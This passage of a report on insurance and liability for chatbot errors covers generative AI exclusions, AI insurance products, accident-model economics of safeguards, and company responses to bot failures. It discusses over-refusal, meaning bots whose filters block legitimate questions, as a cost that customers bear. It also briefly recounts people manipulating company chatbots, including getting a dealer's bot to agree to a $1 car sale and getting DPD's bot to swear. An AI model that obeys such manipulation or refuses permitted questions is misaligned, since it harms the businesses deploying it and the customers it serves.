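Most American insurers build their policies from standard forms written by the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which belongs to the data company Verisk. Cohen Seglias' *New Generative AI Insurance Exclusion* puts the share of US property and casualty policies based on ISO forms at about 82%. Since January 2026, insurers have been able to add three ISO *endorsements*, or amendments, that exclude generative AI:

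- CG 40 47 removes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury "arising out of" generative AI from a general liability policy.
- CG 40 48 removes only personal and advertising injury.
- CG 35 08 removes bodily injury and property damage from a separate policy for products and completed work.

Verisk's three general liability exclusions for generative AI are optional. They define generative AI as a machine-learning system, trained on data, that can create content or responses, according to *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, published by Big "I", the American association of independent insurance agents. That definition includes nearly every chatbot built on a language model, though perhaps not an older bot that selects from prewritten answers.

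If an insurer adds CG 40 47 to an airline's general liability policy, the airline loses cover for both the bleeding passenger's claim and the defamation claim. CG 40 48 removes cover only for the defamation claim. Neither endorsement affects the claim over the wrong refund answer, because the policy already didn't cover it.

The words "arising out of" are broad. Matt Levin of Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace, gives the example of a contractor who uses AI for one estimate and nothing else on the job. If that estimate contributes to a later claim, the exclusion could apply. *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies* (Dubose and Van Houten, 2026) quotes even broader wording from some insurers, which excludes any claim "in any way involving" the insured's use of generative AI.

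Courts may read such wording less broadly than insurers would like. Policyholder Pulse, a legal blog for insurance buyers, says courts interpret exclusions narrowly and have found coverage where the injury could have happened without the excluded conduct. An insurer must also generally defend a whole lawsuit if any part of it might be covered. This duty helps the contractor more than the airline, because a complaint about a chatbot is usually based entirely on what the bot said. The duty would help the airline if the baggage-handling firm also alleged that an employee had repeated the accusation by email.

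W. R. Berkley, an American insurer, wrote a much wider exclusion for its E&O policies and two kinds of management liability insurance. National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions* reproduces this "absolute" exclusion. It excludes any claim based on the use of AI "by any person or entity," and its examples include promises "actually or allegedly made by a chatbot or virtual customer service agent." It also excludes claims that a company trained its staff poorly on AI or failed to notice that someone else's content came from AI.

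For ordinary chatbot errors, Berkley's exclusion matters more than Verisk's because it applies to E&O, the older policy most likely to pay for them. It may even apply to simple scripted bots. Berkley defines AI as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs, which a scripted bot arguably doesn't do. An insurer could argue that the exclusion still applies because it mentions chatbots by name, while a policyholder could argue that the chatbot clause is only an example of using AI and so can't extend to a bot that isn't AI. The same dispute could have arisen over Air Canada's bot in 2022, whose technology the airline never described.

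An insurer can still refuse to pay under a policy that has none of these exclusions. Shumaker's *The New AI Coverage Fight* warns that insurers can contest AI claims under definitions and exclusions their policies already contained.

### How many policies contain an exclusion

Trades Coverage searched filings with state regulators for generative AI exclusions. It found 4,078 records up to 31 July 2026, of which 2,369 were in force (Rosanes, 2026, *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*). There had been none in mid-2025. Nearly all the records concerned insurance that contractors and small businesses commonly buy.

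The title of a later article by the same journalist, *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026), overstates this evidence. The records are filings, some of them for policies other than commercial general liability (CGL). An insurer that files one form in 40 states could produce 40 records, whether it adds the form to no policies or to 100,000. The article does name large insurers that had filed ISO's forms or their own equivalents by April, including Chubb, Travelers, AIG and Berkshire Hathaway.

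Big "I"'s *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* describes a filed form as a "back-pocket tool" that an insurer may use for some customers or none. It reports what Insuraviews, a company that tracks insurance filings, found in forms filed between January and late April. Seven insurers made over 60% of the AI exclusion filings. About 40% of the exclusions were for umbrella and excess policies, which pay when a claim exceeds the limit of the policy beneath them. A company could therefore have cover for the first $1 million of a chatbot claim and none for the next $10 million. Regulators rejected less than 1% of the filings, in some cases because the wording was too broad or did not define generative AI.

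George Lewin-Smith, whose company Testudo sells cover for the excluded losses, predicted before the launch that 95% of insurers would adopt Verisk's exclusions immediately. In July 2026, Joe Lam, who helped write the exclusions at Verisk, still didn't know how many insurers were adopting them (Jergler, 2026, *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*). Alana McMullin, a lawyer interviewed for the same article, expects rapid adoption, but says that a policy excluding something as common as AI is harder to sell and that some insurers may prefer to charge extra for the risk. John Doyle, chief executive of the broker Marsh, said that broad exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

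### Policies written for AI

Several insurers sell affirmative cover, but they sell it to different buyers and pay in different circumstances.

Armilla, a Canadian company, issues policies on behalf of insurers at Lloyd's of London, a market for specialised insurance. Lloyd's lists two Armilla products in *Armilla AI*. Vendors use the first to back a performance guarantee in their contracts, and companies that deploy AI buy the second, a liability policy, according to GARP, an association of risk managers. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Armilla raised its limit to $25 million in January 2026.

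Munich Re, one of the largest reinsurers, has offered aiSure since 2018. An AI vendor guarantees its customers a certain level of performance, and Munich Re reimburses the vendor if it has to pay them for falling short. An airline that uses a vendor's chatbot can't buy aiSure to cover what it owes passengers. The airline benefits only if its vendor has bought the cover and given it a guarantee.

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) advertises up to $50 million of liability cover for AI agents, including for hallucinations and data leaks. It ties the cover to an audit against its own standard, AIUC-1.

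Testudo, which began issuing policies in January 2026 with backing from Lloyd's, comes closest to what a typical deployer needs. Big "I" reports that its policy covers third parties' financial losses from negligent errors or misstatements in AI output, as well as defamation and injury. Testudo wants customers that use a vendor's AI, for instance in a customer service chatbot. It won't insure vendors, or developers that adapt a general model into a specific application. An airline that builds its own bot on a purchased model might therefore not qualify, although its passengers face much the same risk.

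HSB, part of Munich Re, launched a policy for small businesses in March 2026. Leung and colleagues found that its public materials described coverage for intellectual property claims but neither confirmed nor excluded coverage for hallucination. Cowbell, an American insurer of small and medium-sized businesses, announced its policy in November and will start selling it on 1 January 2027.

| Policy | Buyer | What triggers payment | Reported limit |
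|---|---|---|---|
| Armilla liability | Deployers | A claim by a customer or other third party, after the AI performed worse than expected (as reported in 2025) | $25 million |
| Munich Re aiSure | Vendors | The AI falls short of the vendor's performance guarantee | Set for each guarantee |
| AIUC | Companies with AI agents | Agent failures, including hallucinations | $50 million |
| Testudo | Companies using a vendor's AI | A third party's claim over negligent AI output | None reported |
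| HSB | Small businesses | Includes intellectual property claims; unclear for false answers | None reported |
| Cowbell, from January 2027 | Small and medium-sized US businesses | An "AI Incident" | None reported |

### A falling success rate or a single incident

The *Financial Times* reported in 2025 that a single mistake would not trigger Armilla's liability policy, because the insurer had to judge that the AI had fallen below initial expectations. Armilla's example was a chatbot whose accuracy fell from 95% to 85%.

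If an airline's bot gives a million answers a year, 95% accuracy means 50,000 wrong answers, and at first the policy pays for none of the claims they cause. At 85% there are 150,000 wrong answers. It is unclear whether the policy would then cover claims over all of them or only over the additional 100,000. The trigger makes sense for an insurer because it leaves the expected errors with the airline, which knew about them when it launched the bot. It also produces an odd result. A bot that has always been 85% accurate gives just as many wrong answers but never triggers the policy. (Chaucer, one of the insurers behind Armilla, said it would refuse to cover systems that it considered too likely to fail.)

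Both sides also need to measure accuracy the same way before and after the decline. In a random sample of 100 answers, they would expect about 5 errors before the decline and 15 after, so a change this large is fairly easy to detect. It may be harder to agree on what counts as an error.

One conversation could be enough to trigger Cowbell's policy, because the trigger does not depend on a success rate. Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026) lists the events that count as an AI Incident, including an AI tool exceeding its authorised scope, acting without required approval, or producing inaccurate or unsafe output.

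This is the first of these triggers to describe an off-scope statement almost directly. An airline claiming under it would want a written record of what it had authorised the bot to do. Bots often produce inaccurate output, so an insurer offering a trigger this broad has to control its costs in other ways, such as deductibles, limits and a list of the losses it will pay for.

Cowbell's list includes the cost of investigating an incident, correcting a wrong answer and notifying the people who received it. A general liability policy wouldn't normally pay for any of this. The customer claims on the list concern discrimination, copyright or trademark infringement, injury and property damage. The list doesn't mention claims from customers who lose only money. But *Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms* (Bacudo, 2026) describes Cowbell's example of a bookkeeping firm whose AI files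 tax returns using outdated rates. The firm's clients sue over penalties and interest, which are purely financial losses. Cowbell evidently means to cover some such claims, and a buyer should check that the policy does.

The two triggers are eighteen months apart, and Armilla may have broadened its trigger since 2025. Leung and colleagues note that Armilla's public materials now refer to "AI Model Error Liability" and to failures of AI agents.

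### What insurers advertise

Leung and colleagues made the most systematic comparison of these products. They paired 55 threats, such as hallucination, data poisoning and deepfake fraud, with 26 insurance products, including AI policies, older policies and exclusions. Three people independently coded each of the 1,430 pairs from public materials, using language models to help find sources, and settled disagreements by discussion.

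They coded 243 cells as affirmative, 127 as silent and 91 as excluded. The other 969 had no public position, often because the product was unrelated to the threat. Affirmative cells make up 17% of the grid, or 52.7% of the 461 cells with a public position.

The 52.7% is an upper bound on affirmative cover. The researchers coded a cell as affirmative whenever an insurer's product page named the threat, even though they had not seen the policy. A policy's definitions, conditions and exclusions can remove much of what the product page seems to promise, while insurers have little reason to leave cover they sell off the page. Armilla's liability policy, for example, counts as affirmative for hallucination, but under the trigger reported in 2025 a hallucination alone would not have led to a payment. Ryan Specialty's *Why AI Hallucinates and Why That's Now an Insurable Event* warns that standalone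 AI policies commonly require a written policy on AI use and compliance with a recognised governance framework, and that a company that misses one condition may not be paid.

The exclusions are probably undercounted. Leung and colleagues coded Verisk's endorsements as excluding only three threats, but they acknowledge that a broad reading of "arising out of" would exclude many more.

The grid is also a poor guide to how much of a deployer's actual risk insurers will take. It has one row for hallucination and ten for malicious or badly secured add-ons for AI agents, but none for defamation or for a bot that makes unauthorised promises. Eight products expressly covered hallucination, so a deployer worried about false answers does have several to compare.

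### Three losses

In *Moffatt*, a chatbot's wrong answer to one passenger about refunds cost Air Canada $812.02, far less than the deductible on a typical company policy, so no insurer would have paid anything. Insurance becomes relevant when the bot repeats the mistake. If an airline owes several hundred passengers a total of $100,000 and its deductible is $50,000, the insurer pays $50,000 if the policy treats the claims as one loss. If the policy treats each passenger's claim separately, every claim falls below the deductible and the airline pays the full $100,000.

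Testudo's policy seems the best fit for this loss, provided the airline was negligent. An E&O policy might also cover it, unless the policy contains Berkley's exclusion. Armilla's 2025 trigger would require evidence that the bot had become less accurate, but a bot that gives the same wrong answer about one rule could still be 95% accurate overall. Cowbell doesn't sell to large airlines, but it might pay a smaller company's costs of correcting the answer and telling customers, and possibly the customers' claims.

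Suppose an airline's chatbot promises a passenger £400 for a delay, or sells a £1,000 seat for £700. An insurer has objections to covering these losses that it wouldn't have to covering a wrong answer. Liability policies commonly exclude debts that a company owes only because it made a contract, and the insurer can argue that the £300 discount is a bad sale. If the airline pays the £400 to keep the passenger happy when no court would have made it pay, the airline has no legal liability to insure.

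Berkley's policy explicitly excludes a chatbot's unauthorised promises. Armilla told the *Financial Times* that it would have covered Air Canada's loss from selling the tickets at a lower price, but only if the bot had performed worse than expected. An unauthorised promise fits Cowbell's trigger very well, but the resulting loss may not be one the policy lists. The policy covers money lost through unapproved actions, which seems to describe a case where the bot has already paid out £400. It isn't clear that it also covers a company that decides afterwards to honour what the bot said. A company may therefore have better cover if its bot can issue refunds than if it can only promise them.

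Finally, suppose the bot's accuracy slowly falls from 95% to 85%. A deployed language model doesn't usually learn from its conversations, but accuracy can still decline if the airline changes its rules without updating the bot's documents, or if the vendor switches to another model. aiSure was designed for this kind of loss. If the vendor had guaranteed 90% accuracy, it would owe the airline whatever the guarantee specified, and no passenger would have to sue. Armilla's liability policy also fits, but it pays for claims against the airline, not for the decline itself. Testudo's policy would also respond only to claims. Cowbell includes model drift, the usual name for such a decline, in its definition of an AI Incident.

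Insurers have sold cover for one of the three losses, the decline in accuracy, since 2018. A policy whose trigger mentions exceeding authorised scope will not go on sale until next month.

### Claims so far

No insurer appears to have publicly reported paying a claim over a chatbot's false statement, and there appears to be no published ruling on whether a policy covers such a claim. The closest is the Delaware decision on Meta, which concerned the design of social media platforms.

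Chubb (2026) tells customers in a leaflet that AI incidents are "already triggering multi-policy claims and disputes over coverage interpretation," but chatbots are only one possible source of these disputes. Leung and colleagues found no published loss data for any of the AI insurance products in their study. Armilla and AIUC had been selling cover for less than two years, which is too short for many lawsuits to finish. Munich Re has offered aiSure for much longer but does not publish its loss figures.

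Counts of lawsuits are a poor substitute for data on losses. Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* (2026) reports that US lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025. The figure comes from a study Testudo helped produce, starts from a year when few companies used generative AI, and doesn't show what the cases cost. Trout and colleagues point out that many AI cases settle out of court and others finish months or years after the incident.

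Incident records show which failures people notice, but not what those failures cost. In a companion study, Leung and three colleagues compared their list of threats with 3,054 publicly documented AI incidents from 2024 to 2026. Deepfake fraud was the most frequent recent threat, but only three products covered it. Seven products offered affirmative cover for model drift, although the researchers found no recorded incident of it. This doesn't prove that drift is rare, because while a customer can complain about a single wrong answer, only someone who checks many answers over time would notice that the bot is getting worse.

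## Economic theory: how liability changes spending on output guarantees

An airline has less reason to prevent its chatbot's mistakes when it can pass more of their cost to customers, suppliers or insurers. Economists use a simple model of accidents to work out how much a company will spend on prevention in each case. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005), a survey by a Harvard law professor, sets out the model and its main extensions.

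### The accident model

Suppose a deployer spends *x* on safeguards such as filters, tests or staff who read replies. A harmful answer that costs someone *L* occurs with probability *p(x)*. This probability falls as *x* rises, but each extra dollar helps less than the one before. The deployer bears a share *s* of the loss, and others bear the rest. It chooses *x* to minimise its own total cost:

*x* + *s* · *p(x)* · *L*

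The total is lowest when one more dollar of safeguards reduces the deployer's expected payments by one dollar. This happens when −*s* · *p′(x)* · *L* = 1, where *p′(x)* is the change in probability per extra dollar.

If *s* is 1, the deployer weighs the full harm against the cost of preventing it and spends the right amount for society. If *s* is one half, it stops spending when the last dollar still prevents $2 of harm.

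The share of the loss a deployer pays depends on how many customers make a claim, as well as on the law. If only a quarter of misled customers do, the deployer pays at most a quarter of the loss. Shavell points out that people won't sue when a lawsuit costs more than they lost, even if the threat of lawsuits would have prevented far larger losses. In theory, courts could correct for this by multiplying damages. With one claim for every four losses, an award of $8,000 for a $2,000 loss would give the deployer the same incentive as paying $2,000 to every misled customer.

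Competition could replace liability if passengers knew how often each airline's bot was wrong, because they would pay less to fly with airlines whose bots made more errors. When customers know only the average risk, an airline can't charge more for being safer, and in Shavell's model it spends nothing on safety unless it is liable. Passengers today rarely know even the average. The baggage-handling firm that the bot defamed isn't a customer, so it can't punish the airline by flying with another one.

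### A safeguard that costs $13,000

Suppose an airline's bot handles a million conversations a year and produces ten claims of $2,000 each, or $20,000 in total. A safeguard that costs $8,000 a year would prevent 90% of these claims, saving $18,000. It would also reject 10,000 legitimate questions, at an average cost of $0.50 each, because some of these customers would phone an employee instead. These rejections add $5,000, bringing the safeguard's total cost to $13,000.

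A $13,000 safeguard saves an airline $18,000 if the airline bears the whole loss, so it buys the safeguard and comes out $5,000 ahead. If it bears only half the loss, it saves $9,000 and doesn't buy the safeguard. Buying pays off only when the airline bears more than about 72% of the loss ($13,000 divided by $18,000).

Better technology can lower this threshold. If the safeguard made 2,000 false refusals instead of 10,000, it would cost $9,000 in total, and an airline bearing just over half of the loss would buy it. If each of the 10,000 false refusals cost $1, the safeguard would cost as much as it saved, and even an airline bearing the full loss would have no reason to buy it.

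### Strict liability and negligence

Under negligence, unlike strict liability, the airline pays only if it took less care than the court requires. If a court regards the safeguard as reasonable care, an airline that has it owes nothing for the one claim that still occurs, while an airline without it owes damages for all ten, assuming nobody can tell which claim the safeguard would not have prevented. The table shows the airline's total annual cost.

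| Share of the loss the airline pays when liable | No safeguard | Safeguard, strict liability | Safeguard, negligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $20,000 | $15,000 | $13,000 |
| 70% | $14,000 | $14,400 | $13,000 |
| 50% | $10,000 | $14,000 | $13,000 |

An airline that pays the full loss buys the safeguard under either strict liability or negligence. If it pays only 70% of the loss, it buys the safeguard only under negligence, because doing so frees it from all liability. If its share falls below 65%, it does not buy the safeguard under either rule.

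But a negligence court also has to work out which safeguards were worth their cost and what the airline did. Shavell (2024) argues that strict liability encourages every kind of precaution, including those that courts can't effectively police. A court can easily establish whether an airline had a filter, but it will struggle to judge how carefully employees wrote the refund page or how quickly they read complaints. Under a negligence rule, airlines may therefore install good filters and still publish poor documents.

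The rules also affect how much a company uses its bot. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) was the first paper to analyse this effect. Suppose the airline could save $14,000 in staff time by letting the bot answer another million questions, about visas, with the same safeguard costs and risk. Under negligence, it would go ahead because it would pay only $13,000, for the safeguard, even though the remaining $2,000 claim brings the total cost to $15,000. Under strict liability, it would have to pay the full $15,000, so it would leave visa questions to its employees.

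Customers can also prevent losses by checking what the bot tells them. A customer who always receives full compensation has no financial reason to check, so many legal systems reduce or deny compensation to careless victims. Whether customers should check depends on the cost. If a check takes ten cents' worth of a customer's time, a million checks cost $100,000, five times the loss they could prevent. This supports the Canadian tribunal's view that Moffatt didn't have to compare one part of Air Canada's website with another. The Hangzhou judge's advice to consult several sources makes more sense for a rare and important decision, such as choosing a university.

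### Splitting the loss between deployer and vendor

Suppose the airline can keep its documents up to date for $5,000 a year, which would prevent four of the ten claims, and its vendor can test the software for $5,000, which would prevent four others. Each precaution would prevent $8,000 in losses, so both are worthwhile. If the law splits every loss equally, however, each company would spend $5,000 to save itself only $4,000, so neither would act. Shavell shows that this problem is general, because each company takes the right amount of care only if it faces the whole loss, and their shares can't add up to more than 100%.

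A rule based on fault can solve this. If the vendor has tested its software and the airline has neglected its documents, the airline alone pays the $12,000 for the six remaining claims, so it would rather spend the $5,000. The vendor faces the same choice. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) describes a Colorado law that divides liability between developers and deployers according to their relative fault, though only in certain discrimination cases. Such a rule requires courts to judge how careful both companies were.

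Courts could instead charge the full cost of the harm to the party that can prevent it most cheaply. Logue, in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, suggests that for bad financial or legal advice, that party may well be the AI developer or the adviser. As Shavell notes, this approach assumes that one party's precautions are enough alone. But here, the vendor's tests wouldn't correct the airline's outdated refund page.

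The companies could also solve the problem by contract. The economist Ronald Coase argued in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) that if transaction costs are low, the parties will bargain their way to an efficient arrangement whichever of them the law makes liable. If the airline bears every loss, testing is worth $8,000 to it and costs the vendor $5,000, so both gain if the airline pays the vendor any price between those amounts to do the testing.

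This bargain works only if the airline can verify that the vendor did the testing and if negotiating costs less than the $3,000 gain. Negotiating is likely to cost more than that if lawyers have to rewrite a standard contract. The companies also may not know which precautions to bargain over, because, as *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) observes, nobody in the supply chain has a complete picture of the system. The vendor terms that leave almost all of the loss with the deployer are therefore efficient only if deployers can recognise good testing and pay for it.

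The baggage-handling firm can't bargain with an airline over a chatbot it has never heard of. Unless the law makes someone liable for the firm's losses, the airline and the vendor can save money together by ignoring them.

### Recent models of AI developers and deployers

Economists have recently adapted the accident model to AI supply chains. Their conclusions differ largely because they make different assumptions about what buyers know.

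In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) analyzes a market where one model provider serves several competing deployers, such as travel agencies whose chatbots may give unqualified legal advice about cancellations. The provider first decides how much to spend on safety training and then negotiates a fee with each agency. The agencies can add their own training. In the main version, only the agencies pay for accidents. The provider still invests in safety because it can charge more for a safer model, but it may invest too little because bargaining gives it only part of the benefit. The agencies would gain by jointly paying the provider to invest more, but they don't do this when each negotiates separately.

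Tsoy then makes the provider liable as well. If the law only moves part of the agencies' existing liability to the provider, spending on safety stays the same and fees rise to cover the transfer. New liability has two opposite effects. Safety training becomes more valuable because accidents cost more, but the chatbot business becomes less profitable, which reduces what companies are willing to invest in it. The first effect is larger when training can prevent most of the accident costs.

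In this version of Tsoy's model, the provider and each agency negotiate the agency's safety spending together with the fee, which is essentially Coase's bargain. The agencies also know how much the provider has invested. These assumptions explain why the result on shifting liability differs from the example in which an equal split stops both companies from acting. Tsoy also assumes that the agencies are identical and that errors decline with training data according to a fixed formula, and doesn't test the model on real companies.

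De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026), in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, assume that buyers can't see how much the developer has spent on accuracy. In their model, an expert such as a doctor or lawyer buys an AI system's advice, can pay to check it, and then decides whether to take a risk that could harm a client. If the expert is liable, she checks as much as she should, but the developer spends nothing on accuracy because the expert won't pay more for an improvement she can't see. If the developer is liable, it invests in accuracy, but the expert may check too little and take too many risks. If she worries about her reputation, she may instead check too much or avoid the AI altogether.

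Making the expert liable is better only if it leads to checking that is worth its cost. Once the technology is accurate enough, the developer should be liable. Better checking can also weaken the developer's incentive to improve accuracy. If the expert catches 80% of hallucinations, a given improvement in accuracy saves the developer 80% less in liability, so the developer may invest less than is efficient.

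A customer service bot usually answers before any employee can check the reply. That weakens this argument for making the deployer liable, although the model leaves out the documents and instructions that deployers write. De Chiara and colleagues also find that if buyers can observe accuracy, making the user (here, the deployer) liable produces the ideal result. A reliable safety certificate could therefore make deployer liability work much better, because vendors could charge deployers for accuracy they can see.

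Buyers may also overestimate the product's accuracy. In *Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules*, Obidzinski and Oytana (2025) find that users should bear all the liability if they judge the AI's accuracy correctly. If they overestimate it, the manufacturer can profit from their mistake, and making the manufacturer share the liability can help. An airline that trusts a vendor's exaggerated accuracy claims is in much the same position as these users.

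*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) adds that one deployer's checking produces tools, legal precedents and safety knowledge that others can use. Each deployer pays for its own checking but receives only a small part of this wider benefit. In the model, checking disappears as the share of the loss that deployers bear approaches zero.

### A company that cannot pay

A company can't lose more than it owns. Suppose a chatbot vendor has $5 million in assets, and there is a 1% chance each year that a faulty update will cause $50 million in losses across its customers. The expected harm is $500,000 a year, so a $200,000 test that removes the risk is well worth its cost. But even if the vendor is fully liable, it can lose only $5 million, or an expected $50,000 a year, so it skips the test. A $5 million liability cap would have the same effect on a vendor with plenty of money.

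Such a company also has little reason to buy enough insurance. Shavell gives the example of someone with $10,000 who insures against a $100,000 liability. Most of the premium covers the $90,000 of losses that this person could never have paid.

Governments can require companies to hold a minimum amount of assets, but this may exclude small vendors whose products do more good than harm. Governments can also require insurance, which works well if insurers can observe precautions and set premiums accordingly. Otherwise, compulsory insurance may further weaken incentives to take care. Or they can make another company pay, especially one with some control over the risk. De Chiara and colleagues cite a 2005 model by Hay and Spier in which it can be desirable to make manufacturers pay for harm when their customers can't. Applied to chatbots, this would make a vendor pay the part of a loss that a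 bankrupt deployer left unpaid.

### Warranties

Two vendors may sell bots that look equally good in a demonstration, even though one will cause a single $2,000 claim a year and the other will cause ten. A warranty covering these losses would cost the first vendor $2,000 a year and the second $20,000. If the better vendor offers the warranty for an extra $2,000 a year, the worse one can't match it without losing $18,000 a year, so buyers can tell them apart. Michael Spence (1977) and Sanford Grossman (1981) developed this theory of warranties as signals of quality. In Grossman's version, buyers assume the worst about a seller that offers no warranty, which gives every seller except the worst a reason to offer one.

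Most of the vendor terms described earlier contain no warranty of accuracy, but this doesn't prove that the products are bad. A warranty signals quality only if both sides can agree on what counts as a wrong answer, the vendor can afford to pay, and losses depend mainly on the product. Losses can also depend on the customer. For example, an airline that knows its vendor will pay for every wrong answer has little reason to update its refund page.

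Russell Cooper and Thomas Ross analysed this last problem in *Product Warranties and Double Moral Hazard* (1985). When the seller and the buyer can both prevent failures but can't observe each other's efforts, the best warranty generally covers only part of the loss. Both then have some reason to take care, but less than they should. This compromise can work poorly. In the example with two $5,000 precautions, neither company would take precautions if the warranty covered half of each loss.

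A better warranty would divide losses by cause. The vendor could guarantee that the bot's answers match the documents the airline supplied, and the airline could bear the losses from outdated documents. Each company would then pay the full cost of its own failures. To apply this guarantee, they would need logs of which passages the bot used for each answer.

Chan (2026), in *Optimal Medical Liability for AI*, studies a similar problem with AI doctors. Chan finds that making the AI's side pay for its errors gives the right incentives if the medical record distinguishes those errors from the natural course of the disease and from a patient's failure to follow instructions. But developers can also design the record with future lawsuits in mind, which Chan calls "algorithmic defensive design." A vendor that controls a chatbot's logs could likewise design them so that most errors appear to come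 from the airline's documents.

A warranty can also change how the vendor behaves. De Chiara and colleagues suggest that Microsoft's promise to defend paying customers against copyright claims may commit it to spending more on avoiding infringement. Customers can't see that spending, but they know Microsoft will pay if it spends too little. A promise to pay for false answers would work the same way.

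### Insurance and moral hazard

Suppose the airline with ten $2,000 claims a year buys full insurance for $20,000, leaving aside the insurer's expenses and profit. If the premium is the same whether or not the airline buys the $13,000 safeguard, the airline has no reason to buy the safeguard. Economists call this weaker incentive to take care *moral hazard*.

If the insurer can observe the safeguard, it can reduce the premium to $2,000 for an airline that has it. The airline then saves $18,000 in premiums and buys the safeguard, just as it would without insurance. The insurer can also make the safeguard a condition of cover and refuse to pay if the airline has switched it off. Both methods require the insurer to know that the safeguard works and is still running.

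An insurer that can't find this out can leave part of each loss with the airline. With a deductible of $1,500 per claim, preventing nine claims saves the airline $13,500, which is just enough to justify the safeguard. With a deductible of $1,400, it saves $12,600, which is not enough. But the $1,500 deductible leaves the airline insured for only $500 of each $2,000 claim.

Silent cover is especially bad for incentives because insurers set the premium without considering the bot. Trout and colleagues believe that most of insurers' exposure to advanced AI is silent. They recommend that insurers base premiums on test results and safeguards, and encourage or require regular testing. An exclusion strengthens incentives further by leaving the whole loss with the deployer. The spread of AI exclusions should therefore lead deployers that can pay their own losses to spend more on safeguards.

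Shavell argues that moral hazard isn't a good reason to ban liability insurance. If injured people receive full compensation, they lose nothing when the company buys insurance, and the company and its insurer have their own reasons to find the best mix of cover and precautions.

### Withdrawn and muzzled chatbots

A common objection to liability is that companies will withdraw useful bots or make them refuse too many questions. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which some 60% of business leaders said they had deliberately slowed their adoption of AI because of concerns about errors and malfunctions. This suggests companies do hold back, but it doesn't show how much of their concern is about liability. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies, warns in *A guide to crafting a liability regime* that pending lawsuits could impose "massive punishments" on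 general-purpose AI tools for their users' wrongdoing.

The objection is strongest when a company doesn't receive all the benefits of its bot. Suppose a bot saves the airline $14,000 a year in staff time and saves its customers $30,000 worth of time on hold. Under strict liability, the safeguard and the remaining claim cost the airline $15,000. If it can't charge customers for the time they save, it withdraws a bot that produces $44,000 in benefits. Under negligence, it would pay $13,000 and keep the bot. An airline probably recovers some of the customers' benefit, because people prefer to book with a company that answers quickly. If a bot's total benefits are smaller than the harm it causes, the company should withdraw it.

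Excessive refusals are harder to dismiss, because a customer can sue over a wrong answer but rarely over a refusal to answer. If each of the 10,000 false refusals costs a customer $1.20 in wasted time and costs the airline nothing, the airline still gains by paying $8,000 for a safeguard that saves it $18,000. But customers lose $12,000, so the total cost of $20,000 exceeds the saving. Uncertainty about the legal standard can make this worse. Shavell explains that when courts may misjudge a company's care, the company often takes too much care in order to be safe. The airline does bear some of the cost of false refusals when customers give up and phone an employee or book elsewhere, and it would bear more under a guarantee that limited false refusals as well as wrong answers.

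Model developers can become cautious in the same way. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) warns that if regulators make developers responsible for what other companies do with their models, the developers may prohibit modifications outright. An airline might then be unable to adapt a model to its own rules, even if doing so would make the answers more accurate.

Chen and Hua (2024), in *Product Safety in the Age of AI*, study products that can act partly by themselves, such as self-driving cars. They find that making companies pay more than the harm they cause can benefit society by discouraging them from giving a product too much autonomy, even if it also reduces research. By the same reasoning, an airline facing heavy liability might let its bot explain refunds but require an employee to approve each payment. Customers would wait longer for their money, but a faulty update could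 no longer trigger thousands of refunds overnight.

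## What companies did after failures, and evidence from other industries

In theory, a company spends more on safeguards when it bears more of the loss from its chatbot's mistakes. Chatbot failures that made the news are a poor test of this, because most ended without a lawsuit. The companies usually repaired, restricted or withdrew the bot quickly anyway, apparently to end the embarrassment. Better evidence on liability and insurance comes from older industries, including hospitals and petrol stations.

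### Bots that people provoked

In December 2023 a software engineer got the chatbot on a California Chevrolet dealer's website to write a computer program. After his screenshots spread, strangers tried to make the bot act against the dealer's interests, and one got it to agree to sell a car for $1 (Business Insider, *A car dealership added an AI chatbot to its site*, 2023). The bot called this "a legally binding offer — no takesies backsies," according to Futurism, but it was not binding. The vendor, Fullpath, turned off that dealer's bot. About a day later, The Autopian tested Fullpath's chatbots and found that they refused questions unrelated to cars. The only known losses were the vendor's time and the dealer's bot.

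A month later, a customer of the parcel company DPD used its chatbot to try to find a missing parcel. When the bot couldn't help, he got it to swear and write a poem about how bad the company was. DPD blamed a system update from the previous day and said it had immediately disabled the AI part of its chat, according to Fortune (2024). The incident embarrassed DPD, but the company dealt with the bot's behavior before the customer's original problem. TechInformed reported that he still hadn't found his parcel.

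Some people use company bots for unrelated work. In March 2026, developers discovered that the restaurant chain Chipotle's ordering bot could write code. One worked out how the bot's chat connection functioned, and another connected the bot to a coding tool so that anyone could use it for free. Gizmodo's *Should You Hijack a Corporate AI Chatbot for Free Tokens?* reports that Chipotle quickly changed the bot to prevent this and had not sued. Yafit Lev-Aritz, a law professor quoted in the article, doubted that the misuse had meaningfully affected Chipotle's costs. Chipotle or its suppliers bore any cost, so they had a reason to stop the misuse even without being liable to customers.

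Someone persuaded the clothing company Gap's chatbot to discuss sex toys and Nazi Germany. Sierra, the chatbot's vendor, apologised to Gap, according to The Information.

Strict filters can embarrass a company too. In January 2025, the chatbot of the British bank Virgin Money reprimanded a customer for typing the word "virgin" (Hogg, 2025, *Virgin Money chatbot tells off customer who typed word 'virgin'*). A filter against rude language had apparently blocked the bank's own name.

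### Answers that customers believed

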